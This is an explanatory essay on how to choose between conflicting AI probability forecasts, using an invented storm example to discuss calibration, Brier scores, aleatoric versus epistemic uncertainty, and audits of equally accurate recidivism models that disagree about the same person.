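# Deciding between AI forecasts that cannot be checked in advance

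## Two forecasts and no test before the decision

An AI forecast is a prediction, usually a probability, that a model trained on past data makes about something nobody has yet observed. Doctors, lenders and weather services act on these forecasts, and sometimes two models with good records give them conflicting probabilities for the same case. The forecasts may differ because of an error that better data or a better model would remove, or because present conditions do not yet determine the outcome. These causes are hard to tell apart, and people often have to decide before anyone can do so.

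Suppose a coastal town must decide tonight whether to act against a storm. AI model A gives an 80% chance that the storm will strike, and AI model B gives 5%. Both have good records, and no observation due before the deadline will show which forecast is better. By morning everyone will know whether the storm came, but that will be too late for the town's decision and may not help much in judging the models.

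### What the 80% means

The storm will either strike tonight or not, so a forecast of 80% must describe something more than tonight's outcome alone. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) explains forecasts in terms of groups of events: of 100 events with a forecast of 0.6, we expect about 60 to happen, and of 100 with a forecast of 0.9, about 90. Good forecasts let us predict how many of the events will happen, but not which ones.

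On this account every probability comes out of a "prediction method". Someone chooses what to measure about the situation, and then chooses a function that turns the measurements into a number. A different choice at either step can give a different number, so the probability is not a property of the storm. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, ends up somewhere similar after a long survey of what people have meant by a one-off probability. His first example is the television weather forecast, where different forecasters give different chances of rain for the same day. He concludes that an individual risk has a definite value only relative to a stated body of information, and that even then nobody can usually compute it. So if model A takes in sea temperatures that model B lacks, 80% and 5% could each be a fair number given the inputs. (They would not be equally useful.)

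*Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* argues that probabilities are about single cases rather than groups, because anyone who acts on one, such as a patient choosing a treatment, is deciding about one case. Appealing to long sequences doesn't fully remove the uncertainty, since even 10,000 coin tosses are only very likely to come out close to half heads. This seems to describe the town's predicament correctly, since the town faces this storm once. But the argument is about how people use a probability, and checking one still takes many cases.

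A single outcome gives some evidence about which forecast was better. If the storm strikes, the evidence favours model A by a factor of sixteen (0.80 against 0.05). If it stays away, the evidence favours model B by a factor of nearly five (0.95 against 0.20). But the outcome cannot show that 80% was the right number, because a strike fits 70% or 90% about as well and fits 100% best. A direct check would compare the forecast with the true chance, but *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2011) points out that nobody knows the true chance.

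### Calibration and the Brier score

People can check a model's past forecasts. The usual first test is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. Höltgen defines calibration more broadly, so that the forecasts for any chosen set of events should add up to the number that occur. Under either definition, calibration alone is a weak test. If storms strike a town on 20 nights in 100, a model that forecasts a 20% chance every night is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people tell which nights are more likely to have storms.

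The Brier score penalises that kind of vagueness. It is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better. If tonight's storm strikes, model A's squared error is (1 − 0.80)² = 0.04 and model B's is (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025. If it does not, the squared errors are 0.64 for A and 0.0025 for B.

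Brier introduced the score at the U.S. Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He counted the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are twice today's. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill who forecast 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

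Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything but what they believed, and his score achieves this. If storms strike on 80% of nights of a certain kind, a forecast of 80% on each of them averages 0.16, while a forecast of 100% averages a worse 0.20. More generally, the true probabilities get the lowest expected score of any model. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) concludes from this that if the data establish that one model scores worse than another, the worse one cannot be giving the true probabilities.

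That sounds like a way of choosing between models A and B, but two models can tie. Here is an invented record of 100 nights with 20 storms:

| Model A's forecast | Model B's forecast | Nights | Storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 18 | 15 |
| 80% | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| 5% | 80% | 2 | 1 |
| 5% | 5% | 78 | 3 |

Model A gave an 80% chance of a storm on 20 nights, and storms struck on 16 of them. It gave 5% on 80 nights, and storms struck on 4. Model A was therefore perfectly calibrated, and model B has the same counts. Each has a Brier score of 0.07, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 20% every night. The two records are equally good, but only two of the hundred nights looked like tonight, and a storm struck on one of them. Even if model B's 5% were correct for such nights, there would be at least one storm in two nights about one time in ten, so this is very weak evidence against model B.

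### Chance, ignorance and disagreement

Forecasters usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. They attribute aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, dice) to chance in the process itself, so it remains however well anyone understands that process. They attribute epistemic uncertainty to the forecaster's lack of knowledge. If model A described the weather perfectly, the 20% chance that the storm turns away would be aleatoric. The town's doubt about whether to believe model A or model B is epistemic.

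Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, give the textbook distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Variation in how long components of the same kind last is aleatory, objective and irreducible. Uncertainty about the failure rate of a new technology is epistemic, and research reduces it.

I̶t is doubtful that the line is so firm.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could beat even odds. Höltgen gives a real example from the 1960s, when Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than chance and took it into casinos. Part of what the casinos treated as luck was uncertainty that Thorp and Shannon could reduce with more information. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point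 about machine learning, where measuring additional features can shrink uncertainty that looked irreducible. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty marks where an analyst decided to stop refining the model, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also ties it to the chosen class of models. The label "irreducible" therefore means little unless the data in question are specified, as they are in the formal definitions.

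The economist Frank Knight made a different distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. With a risk, someone knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with a die, or from statistics, as with fire insurance. Knight's example of uncertainty is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. The manufacturer can estimate the outcome, and even how good his estimate is, but his situation is so close to unique that nobody can tabulate enough similar cases.

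Knight thought the difference between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty was one of degree, because nothing is absolutely unique and any case can be grouped with others if similarity is defined loosely enough. He also held that the difference doesn't matter to the conduct of a person facing a single isolated case, though he thought such isolation was rare outside decisions that stake a whole fortune or a life. Höltgen reads Knight's uncertainty as the absence of any trusted prediction method. The town's problem is slightly different because it has two methods with some claim to trust.

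Deep uncertainty is a term from policy analysis. The American research institute RAND defines it in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right models, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. The models and probabilities concern forecasts, but how to value the outcomes depends on what people want, so two towns with identical forecasts could still disagree about it.

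The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty doesn't match Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, or the distinction between agreement and dispute. If someone has already thrown a die and hidden it under a cup, the result is fixed and only knowledge is missing, but everyone still puts the chance of a six at one in six. The uncertainty is therefore epistemic, but it is also measurable risk. A new machine may break down tonight by pure chance when nobody has any record of how often such machines fail. That uncertainty is aleatoric but, in Knight's sense, unmeasurable.

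Deep uncertainty also need not be irreducible. Two experts may disagree completely about how a storm will develop until a reading from the right place settles the question. Uncertainty can also be irreducible without being deep. No ordinary gambler can reduce the uncertainty about the next throw of a fair die beforehand, but nobody disagrees about the model or the odds. Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, nevertheless writes of "irreducible, or deep, uncertainty" as though they were the same.

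Researchers have not settled how to classify deep uncertainty, either. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* groups it with Knight's uncertainty in a third category, "ontological" uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the variables and the class of models are adequate. Kutej and Rass associate the methods for handling deep uncertainty with severe epistemic uncertainty, among other conditions, and reserve a separate category, ignorance, for outcomes or mechanisms that nobody can meaningfully describe. *Position* (2025) shows that even the amount of epistemic uncertainty can depend on the definition. When only two opposed candidates remain, one definition makes it maximal and another makes it close to zero.

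### Why no check comes in time

Asking what prevents a check is probably more useful to the town. The event may not have happened yet, there may be no record of comparable cases, or the available data may fit both models equally well. These obstacles often occur together, but different evidence is relevant to each.

When the event lies in the future, the most obvious evidence is the outcome, which comes after the decision and then counts as one entry in a record, with the limited weight worked out above. Simulations that start from slightly different conditions can help beforehand with the question of whether the future is already settled. If tiny changes at the start send a simulated storm to different coasts, present measurements may not determine where the real one goes, although that inference is only as good as the simulation. Some unknown facts, however, are not in the future. Dawid's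 examples include Barack Obama's remark that the raid on Osama bin Laden's suspected hiding place was "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was either there or not before the raid began, and finding out required only a way to look.

A missing record of comparable cases is Knight's problem, and waiting for tonight's outcome barely helps with it. Suppose the storm formed further north than any storm in either model's record. Somebody then has to judge how far northern storms behave like the others, because the models' good scores count only to that extent. The choice of comparison group can change the number a great deal. Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. That figure presumably came, as Höltgen says, from statistics on women with the same gene mutation, and doctors who grouped patients differently could have reached another. A longer record of similar cases,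 with the forecasts written down before the outcomes, would help with this problem. Forecasting tournaments produce such records, but a good average on other sorts of question is informative only to the extent that the questions are alike. Höltgen allows that past calibration always gives some reason, even if a small one, to believe the next forecast, but warns that calibration over only a handful of grave decisions is too much to assume.

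The remaining obstacle is that the available observations may be uninformative about the forecast, and it is the one most easily mistaken for a shortage of data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the observations come from one setting, where the results are fair coin flips regardless of some hidden fact. The forecast concerns a second setting, where the hidden fact determines the result. The forecaster would learn nothing about that fact from a million more observations in the first setting, but could establish it with a single observation in the second.

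Models A and B could be in a similar position if they agree on every kind of weather that the town's instruments have recorded and differ only on storms from an unusual direction. The town would then need observations on which the two models give different numbers, such as a reading from a buoy in the right place or the results of many more nights like the two in the table. Audits of equally accurate models can show how often such conflicts arise, but not which model is better. Another hundred nights on which both models give 5% would lengthen both records but would not help the town choose between them.

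## What makes uncertainty irreducible: definitions and proofs

A reading from a well-placed buoy would help the town if its uncertainty came from not knowing which model to believe, but not if it came from chance. Machine-learning researchers have a standard formula for splitting a forecast's uncertainty into these two parts. The formula is easy to apply to models A and B, but there are good reasons to be wary of the result.

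### Splitting the uncertainty about the storm

The formula measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy. For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, 1 bit, at a probability of 50%. A forecaster with several models gives each one a weight and averages their probabilities into a pooled probability. The entropy of the pooled probability then splits exactly:

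total entropy = average entropy within the models + mutual information between model and outcome.

The average entropy within the models is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned which model was right. Researchers treat it as the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the uncertainty that learning this would remove, on average, and researchers treat it as the epistemic part.

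Suppose the town gives models A and B equal weight. The pooled probability of a strike is 0.425, which has an entropy of 0.98 bits. Model A's forecast of 80% has an entropy of 0.72 bits and model B's forecast of 5% has 0.29, so their average is 0.50. The other 0.48 bits are mutual information. On this measure, about half of the town's uncertainty is chance and half is ignorance about which model is right.

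The proportions change if the town trusts one model more than the other. They also change if it measures uncertainty by variance, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* does:

| Measure and weights | Total | Average within the models | Between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits), equal weights | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Entropy (bits), 90% of the weight on model A | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Variance, equal weights | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

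The 0.50 bits of chance in the atmosphere come from the models' own probabilities, not from a measurement, so if those probabilities are wrong, the 0.50 is wrong too. An ocean current that neither model includes might determine where every storm of this kind goes, in which case all of the town's uncertainty is ignorance and none of it is chance. Or the true chance of a strike might be 50%, in which case chance alone accounts for a full bit, which is more than the town's estimate of its total uncertainty.

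Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the average entropy within the models is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. For example, suppose someone treats every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. The formula attributes 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the next toss to chance and 0.28 bits to ignorance. After a million tosses, a full bit of uncertainty about the next one will remain if the coin is fair, but almost none if it has two heads. The 0.72 bits is an average over all the biases the person considers possible, so it can be far from the value for the actual coin.

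Bickford Smith and colleagues found such errors even in very simple simulations, where the calculations were exact and the model was certain to converge on the truth eventually. The errors shrank as data accumulated. The researchers also cite earlier experiments with little data, whose results suggest that assuming all the uncertainty would disappear would have been more accurate than using the mutual information.

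### Two models that are both certain

People also disagree about what ignorance is. In the blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) work through the earlier case of a learner, a program that must predict "yes" or "no". It has ruled out every model except one that gives "yes" a probability of 100% and one that gives it 0%.

With equal weights, the pooled probability is 50%, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model assigns a probability of 0 or 1, so the average entropy within the models is zero and all of the total entropy is mutual information. By this definition, the learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum.

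Another definition measures epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible. The learner began with every probability from 0 to 1 and has eliminated all but two, so by this definition its epistemic uncertainty must be close to zero. This follows from the axioms in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer and colleagues, 2022), which require ignorance to fall as the set of possible models shrinks. Mutual information breaks that rule, because it was 0.28 bits for the person who knew nothing about the coin and is 1 bit for the learner that has eliminated almost every model. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures how far the models diverge rather than ignorance.

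A third group of researchers measures epistemic uncertainty by how much training data lies near the case in question. They would say the example doesn't contain enough information to answer.

Divergence seems more useful for the town to measure, because two opposed forecasts leave it unsure what to do no matter how many other models the evidence has eliminated. But high divergence does not necessarily mean that the problem is hard to solve, since one observation would be enough to tell the learner's two models apart.

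### Whether the two estimates can be separated in practice

If the formula worked as intended, it would score some cases high on aleatoric uncertainty (chance) and low on epistemic uncertainty (ignorance), and others the reverse. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, 2024) tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained classifiers using twelve methods that produce a range of probabilities for each image instead of a single one, then used the formula to rank the images once by aleatoric uncertainty and once by epistemic uncertainty.

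The two rankings were nearly the same for all twelve methods, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of smaller images, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

Some of this overlap is real, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, so the classifiers were trained on fewer of them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable part by using disagreement among human labellers as a stand-in for chance, and got a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two estimators, an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and a separate measure of how much a new image differs from the training images.

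That pair suggests that the two kinds of uncertainty can be told apart to some extent, though not by the formula. The evidence is modest because the measure of unfamiliarity was trained on the same type of corrupted image used in the test, and it lost its advantage when the corruption was one step more severe. Disagreement among labellers is also a doubtful stand-in for chance, since a sharper photograph might resolve some of the disagreements.

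One reason to expect the two estimates to be entangled is that the town doesn't know how much chance the storm involves until it knows which model is right. The storm involves 0.72 bits of chance if model A is right and 0.29 bits if model B is right. Kirchhof and colleagues quote Hüllermeier and others making the same point about any forecaster who is epistemically uncertain.

### Data that never reduce the uncertainty

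According to Young, the definition that machine-learning papers cite most comes from Kendall and Gal (2017), who describe epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Young proves that this definition and the mutual-information formula cannot both be right, using the case introduced earlier in which all the observations come from the wrong setting. In terms of storms, the construction goes like this:

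1. Every storm in the record came from the south. Each had a 50% chance of striking the town, purely by luck.
2. A current off the northern coast runs either towards the town or away from it, with equal probability. Nobody knows which, and it has no effect on southern storms.
3. A northern storm strikes if the current runs towards the town and misses if it runs away.
4. Tonight's storm is coming from the north.

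The chance of a strike is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Anyone who knew the direction of the current would have no uncertainty left, so the whole bit is epistemic under the formula. But more southern storms would never reduce it, so by Kendall and Gal's definition it isn't epistemic. It can't be aleatoric either, because the aleatoric part is zero under the formula. A single earlier northern storm would have removed all of it.

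Young concludes that "reducible" describes an uncertainty together with the data that someone is able to collect. This gives a division into three:

- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the hidden fact.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the same source.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source.

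Young argues that a definition based on "enough data" has to say which data it means. To the objection that nobody means "more of the same data" literally, and that "enough data" always included the right data, Young replies that this concedes the point. Common practice also treats more data as more of the same. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source, and researchers often validate a measure of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows. *JUCAL* likewise defines aleatoric uncertainty as what remains however many more observations come from the same distribution.

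A record with no information about the current is an extreme case, but Young shows that the problem shrinks only gradually as records become more informative. Suppose that a northern storm is either 90% or 10% likely to strike, depending on the current's direction. The uncertainty is 0.53 bits of ignorance and 0.47 bits of chance. After ten northern storms, less than 0.01 bits of the ignorance would remain on average. But if only one storm in a thousand comes from the north, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the ignorance remains, on average, after 780 storms in total. More data would eventually help, but collecting enough could perhaps take longer than the lifetimes of the town's current residents.

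Extra data can increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two fair coins lie under separate cups, and a forecaster has to predict the right-hand one. Looking at the left-hand coin would not help, so the formula counts the full bit of uncertainty as aleatoric. Then a reliable witness reports that the coins match. The chance of heads is still 50%, but looking at the left-hand coin would now reveal the right-hand one, so the same bit has become epistemic. Young gives this case in abstract form. In one of Young's simulations, where the hidden fact mattered only outside the observed range, epistemic uncertainty grew by about a quarter as the number of observations inside the range rose from 2 to 32.

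These proofs, from a preprint, concern cases that Young designed. They show that mechanism-reducible uncertainty can exist, but not how common it is in weather forecasting or anywhere else.

### What disagreement between models reveals

Forecasters rarely know the full list of possible worlds, so they can't calculate the mutual information directly. They usually train an ensemble of models from different random starting points and treat the spread of the models' forecasts as the epistemic uncertainty. Young argues that this spread depends mainly on how the models were trained.

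When training has a single best solution, well-trained models all reach it. For northern storms, that solution is to forecast 50%, so the models all agree even though their ignorance of the current has not decreased. Young measured this by training ensembles of eight small neural networks on the version with 0.53 bits of ignorance. The networks' disagreement fell from about 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end.

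When many solutions fit the data equally well, models end up with different ones because their starting values differed. For a simple linear model, Young shows that the spread among them depends on the size of the random starting values, a setting the programmer chooses. The 75-point gap between models A and B could come partly from choices like that. If both had given 40%, their agreement would not have shown that the town was well informed.

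Calibration doesn't expose the problem either. Across many towns with unknown currents, a forecast of 50% for every northern storm would be perfectly calibrated.

Young offers one test of whether data from the usual source are informative. If the epistemic part of the uncertainty falls clearly as the data accumulate, they must be. In simulations, the test detected informative data in all ten runs that had them and gave no false positives in ten runs that didn't. But seeing no clear fall proves little, because the uncertainty might be falling too slowly to notice. The test also needs a trustworthy measure of the epistemic part, which is available in artificial problems where the researcher has written down all the possibilities. Young leaves open whether anything similar could work for ordinary models, so the town has no such test for A and B.

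### When only the storm itself can settle the question

Suppose no other northern storm will arrive before tonight's and nobody can measure the current. The town could then remove the uncertainty only by observing the event it is trying to forecast. The uncertainty is still epistemic according to the formula, since someone who knew the current would have none. It is also irreducible for tonight's decision, because no data the town could get before the deadline would change the 50%.

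In defining irreducible uncertainty, we can't count the event's outcome as data. Watching a die land removes all uncertainty about that throw, so if the outcome counted, all uncertainty would be reducible and the term "irreducible" would be useless.

The difference between ignorance and chance would affect what the town can predict about the next storm. If the current determines whether a storm strikes, the town can predict the next northern storm from tonight's outcome, provided that the current hasn't changed. It can't do this if strikes are a matter of chance. Models A and B fall somewhere between these extremes. If the town gives them equal weight and one of them is exactly right about storms like this, a strike would raise the weight on model A from 50% to 94%, and a miss would lower it to 17%. This large change depends entirely on the assumption that one of the two models is right.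 When an event can happen only once, there is no next case to predict, so the difference between chance and ignorance never has any practical effect.

### Whether the distinction is in the world or in the model

Uncertainty as chance and uncertainty as missing knowledge are both old ideas. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) find the idea of chance in Pascal and Fermat's work on how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Soon afterwards, Pascal used the idea of missing knowledge when he treated belief in God as a wager on a fact that is either true or false.

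Many engineers regard the distinction as the modeller's choice. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, say that modellers call an uncertainty epistemic if they think they could reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatory if they foresee no way to do so. Kirchhof and colleagues apply this to a chatbot's uncertainty about what a user means. This uncertainty is irreducible given only the conversation so far, but the chatbot can ask a question, which makes it reducible until the chatbot stops asking. The labels get confused in practice. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* describes a method whose designers called the uncertainty from ambiguous questions aleatoric, even though they proposed to reduce it by asking the user for clarification.

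In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel on earthquake risk described two ways to model earthquakes in a region. Analysts can treat them as random events, or they can model individual faults whose positions and stresses they don't know. Both models give about the same average hazard, but the fault model has far more epistemic uncertainty because it treats as unknown facts what the other model treats as randomness.

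Someone could redescribe model A's 80% in the same way, as an 80% chance that an unmeasured current makes a strike certain and a 20% chance that the current makes a strike impossible. All the aleatoric uncertainty would become epistemic, although nobody had learned anything. The mean probability would stay at 80%, but the median would rise from 80% to 100%. The panel warned that this can affect real decisions, because some people who use hazard estimates prefer the median to the mean.

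Researchers also disagree about how to classify the errors of a model that is too simple. If the chance of a storm rises and then falls with sea temperature, a model that can only fit a straight line will keep making errors however much data it has. Kirchhof and colleagues report that some researchers count those errors as aleatoric for that reason. Others count them as epistemic because a better model would remove them.

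Other authors defend the distinction between uncertainty from chance (aleatory) and uncertainty from limited knowledge (epistemic). Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, hold that the two have different sources and fundamentally different meanings, but accept that they mix in practice. For example, engineers treat the wind on a building as random but estimate its statistics from past records, so Li and colleagues say that even the model of chance is a product of limited knowledge. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives a case where the distinction is clearly useful. Experiments can establish how often a detector gives false alarms, but the timing of the next one would still be random.

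Bickford Smith and colleagues would start instead with the decision someone has to make and the loss from each possible mistake. Uncertainty is then the loss the person expects after choosing the best available action. This equals the variance if the task is to state a number and the loss is squared error. It equals the entropy if the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The rows of the table therefore suit different purposes.

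The town could use its own losses instead. Suppose protecting the town means a loss of 1 and prevents all damage, while a strike on an unprotected town means a loss of 100. Protection is better under either model, since even a 5% chance of a strike gives an expected loss of 5. Learning which model was right would not reduce the expected loss, so by this measure none of the town's uncertainty comes from the disagreement between the models.

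Bickford Smith and colleagues also require a method of learning from data and a policy for collecting data before they say how much of an uncertainty is reducible. Because nobody has unlimited data, they advise estimating how much a particular, finite set of new observations is likely to reduce the uncertainty, rather than relying on the split between what unlimited data would and would not remove. This seems the most useful approach for the town, which can list the observations it could make before tonight. But they acknowledge that judging what new observations would be worth requires predicting them with a model that may itself be wrong, and the town would have the same problem.

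### The objection that everything is ignorance

A more radical view is that chance does not exist outside quantum physics, so there is none to measure. On this view, someone who knew the exact state of the air and sea and could do the calculations would know whether the storm was going to strike. The earthquake hazard guidance that the National Academies panel was reviewing cites philosophers of probability who believe that, conceptually, all uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* explains that quantum physics is an exception because, in the standard theory, physical law makes events such as radioactive decay random, and a more detailed model would not make them predictable.

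The objection may well be right about storms, but it doesn't help the town, which can't obtain the exact state of the air and sea by tonight. (Tiny measurement errors may also grow quickly, which researchers can test in weather simulations.) Only information that someone could obtain and use in time matters for the decision. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* makes a similar point when it says that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on which experiments are available.

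One drawback of this answer is that two towns facing the same storm could have different amounts of irreducible uncertainty because only one of them owns a buoy. Another is that people could call an uncertainty irreducible simply because they hadn't looked hard for a way to reduce it, as the casinos presumably hadn't before Thorp and Shannon arrived.

The earthquake panel's coin example still supports the answer. Like the die under the cup, a coin that has landed unseen leaves only epistemic uncertainty, but a rational person would accept the same bets on it as before the toss. By that reasoning, a town willing to act on a pooled probability of 42.5% should act the same way whether that probability reflects chance or ignorance.

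The panel thought the important question was how much the estimate might change while the decision still mattered. Its example was a facility that meets the safety limit when it opens. If the estimated earthquake hazard later rises above the limit, the owner must pay for expensive strengthening, while a fall in the estimate saves very little. The owner therefore has a reason to build more strongly at the start when new research is likely to move the estimate than when it isn't, even if today's best estimate is the same in both cases.

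## Audits of equally accurate models that disagree about the same person

Models A and B have been equally accurate in the past but make contradictory predictions about tonight. Researchers have looked for similar disagreements among models that make predictions about people, where someone's parole or loan can depend on which of two equally accurate models an institution happens to use. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) defines predictive multiplicity as models with nearly equal overall accuracy giving conflicting predictions for the same case.

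An audit usually starts with the most accurate model the auditors can find, called the baseline, and considers every other model whose error rate is within a chosen margin of the baseline's. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. A margin of zero would be too strict, because a model that did slightly worse on past data may do slightly better on new cases.

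### Counting the people affected

Marx and colleagues use two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the institution replaced the baseline with a single other model.

Here is an invented example with ten people and three models, each of which is wrong about three people:

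| Person | Reoffended? | Baseline | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 to 10 | no | no | no | no |

Model X's predictions differ from the baseline's for persons 1 and 2, and model Y's differ for persons 3 and 4. Four of the ten people could get a different prediction, so ambiguity is 40%. But switching to either model would change only two predictions, so discrepancy is 20%.

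Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy on data about 5,380 people assessed with COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. The best linear model (one that adds up weighted features) had an error rate of 32.7%. For each person, the researchers then searched for the most accurate linear model that gave that person the opposite prediction. Ambiguity, the share of people for whom this model's error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's, was 44%. Discrepancy was 17%. Across eight datasets on reoffending and failure to appear in court, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the data on violent reoffending, 72.9% of African-Americans could get a conflicting prediction, compared with 37.2% of white people.

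High accuracy limits discrepancy, because two models can contradict each other about a person only if one of them is wrong. The share of people they disagree about therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates. That limit is about 66% for the COMPAS models, which rules out very little, but only 4% for two models that are each wrong about 2% of cases.

### Seventy-eight models of who returns to prison

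Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, audited models for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help staff assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Its ratings inform decisions about parole and the conditions of a sentence.

Singh and Castillo first needed to know who had reoffended. A return to prison doesn't always mean a new offence, because courts are slow and people sometimes go back for a crime they committed before their first sentence. The pair turned the legal rules into an algorithm and revised it until its labels matched those of researchers at the Catalan Department of Justice. This gave them outcomes for 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended within five years.

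Each model was a points system using RisCanvi's 43 features, such as education and age at first offence. It predicted reoffending if a person's total passed a threshold. The researchers allowed no negative points, so that progress in prison could never raise a prisoner's score. They searched for accurate models from ten random starting points. Starting from each result, they then searched for models that were within one percentage point of its accuracy but had more equal error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The searches produced 78 models in total.

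All 78 models gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people in the test. For the other 30% or so, more than 500 people, the prediction depended on which model was used. Two models picked at random still agreed about 91% of people, because the models split unevenly on most of the contested cases. A random pair disagreed on only three in ten of those cases.

Singh and Castillo conclude that many equally accurate models don't necessarily produce severe predictive multiplicity. They prove a lower limit on how often models with given error rates must agree. If 78 models are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the first models in the search, two models picked at random could agree as little as 54% of the time. The actual models agreed far more often, even though they gave quite different numbers of points to the same features. They disagreed mostly about people whose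 scores were close to the threshold.

The 30% is probably an underestimate. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that their search can't rule out other good models that would change a given person's prediction. A limited search can miss a lot. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 44% with an exact search, but only 10% with a simpler method that fitted 1,100 models using standard software. The Catalan models also had to meet extra conditions on fairness and on the direction of each feature's effect, which may have made them more alike.

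### Whether the choice between equal models is arbitrary

When equally accurate models disagree about a person, an institution can't justify its decision about that person by citing the accuracy of the model it picked. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, object that such decisions can be unjustified and arbitrary, because a loan applicant's result may depend on a random starting value in training. They cite an experiment in which the statistician Leo Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starts and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

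Some of the apparent conflict comes from turning probabilities into yes or no. If one model gives a person a 49% risk and another gives 51%, a 50% threshold produces opposite answers from nearly equal estimates. Hsu and Calmon propose a measure that uses the probabilities themselves. It is 2 raised to the power of the mutual information between model and outcome, with the models weighted to make that information as large as possible. For a yes-or-no outcome, it runs from 1, when all the models give the same probability, to 2, when one model gives "yes" a probability of 100% and another gives it 0%. The models at 49% and 51% score about 1.0002. Models A and B, at 80% and 5%, score 1.40, so their conflict isn't just an effect of the threshold.

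An institution could choose among the tied models by another criterion, such as fairness between groups. Marx and colleagues support this if the institution really has that goal, but not as a way to remove the disagreement. Many models may also remain tied on the new criterion. When Marx and colleagues selected the COMPAS models with the most equal accuracy across ethnic groups, 102 models were within one percentage point of the best on that criterion.

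Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces, so the system would predict reoffending only if all the models did. They defend this with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and they point out that prisoners rarely have the information to challenge a score themselves.

The rule also did well in the test:

| Model or rule | Accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
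|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Single points system, average of ten | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

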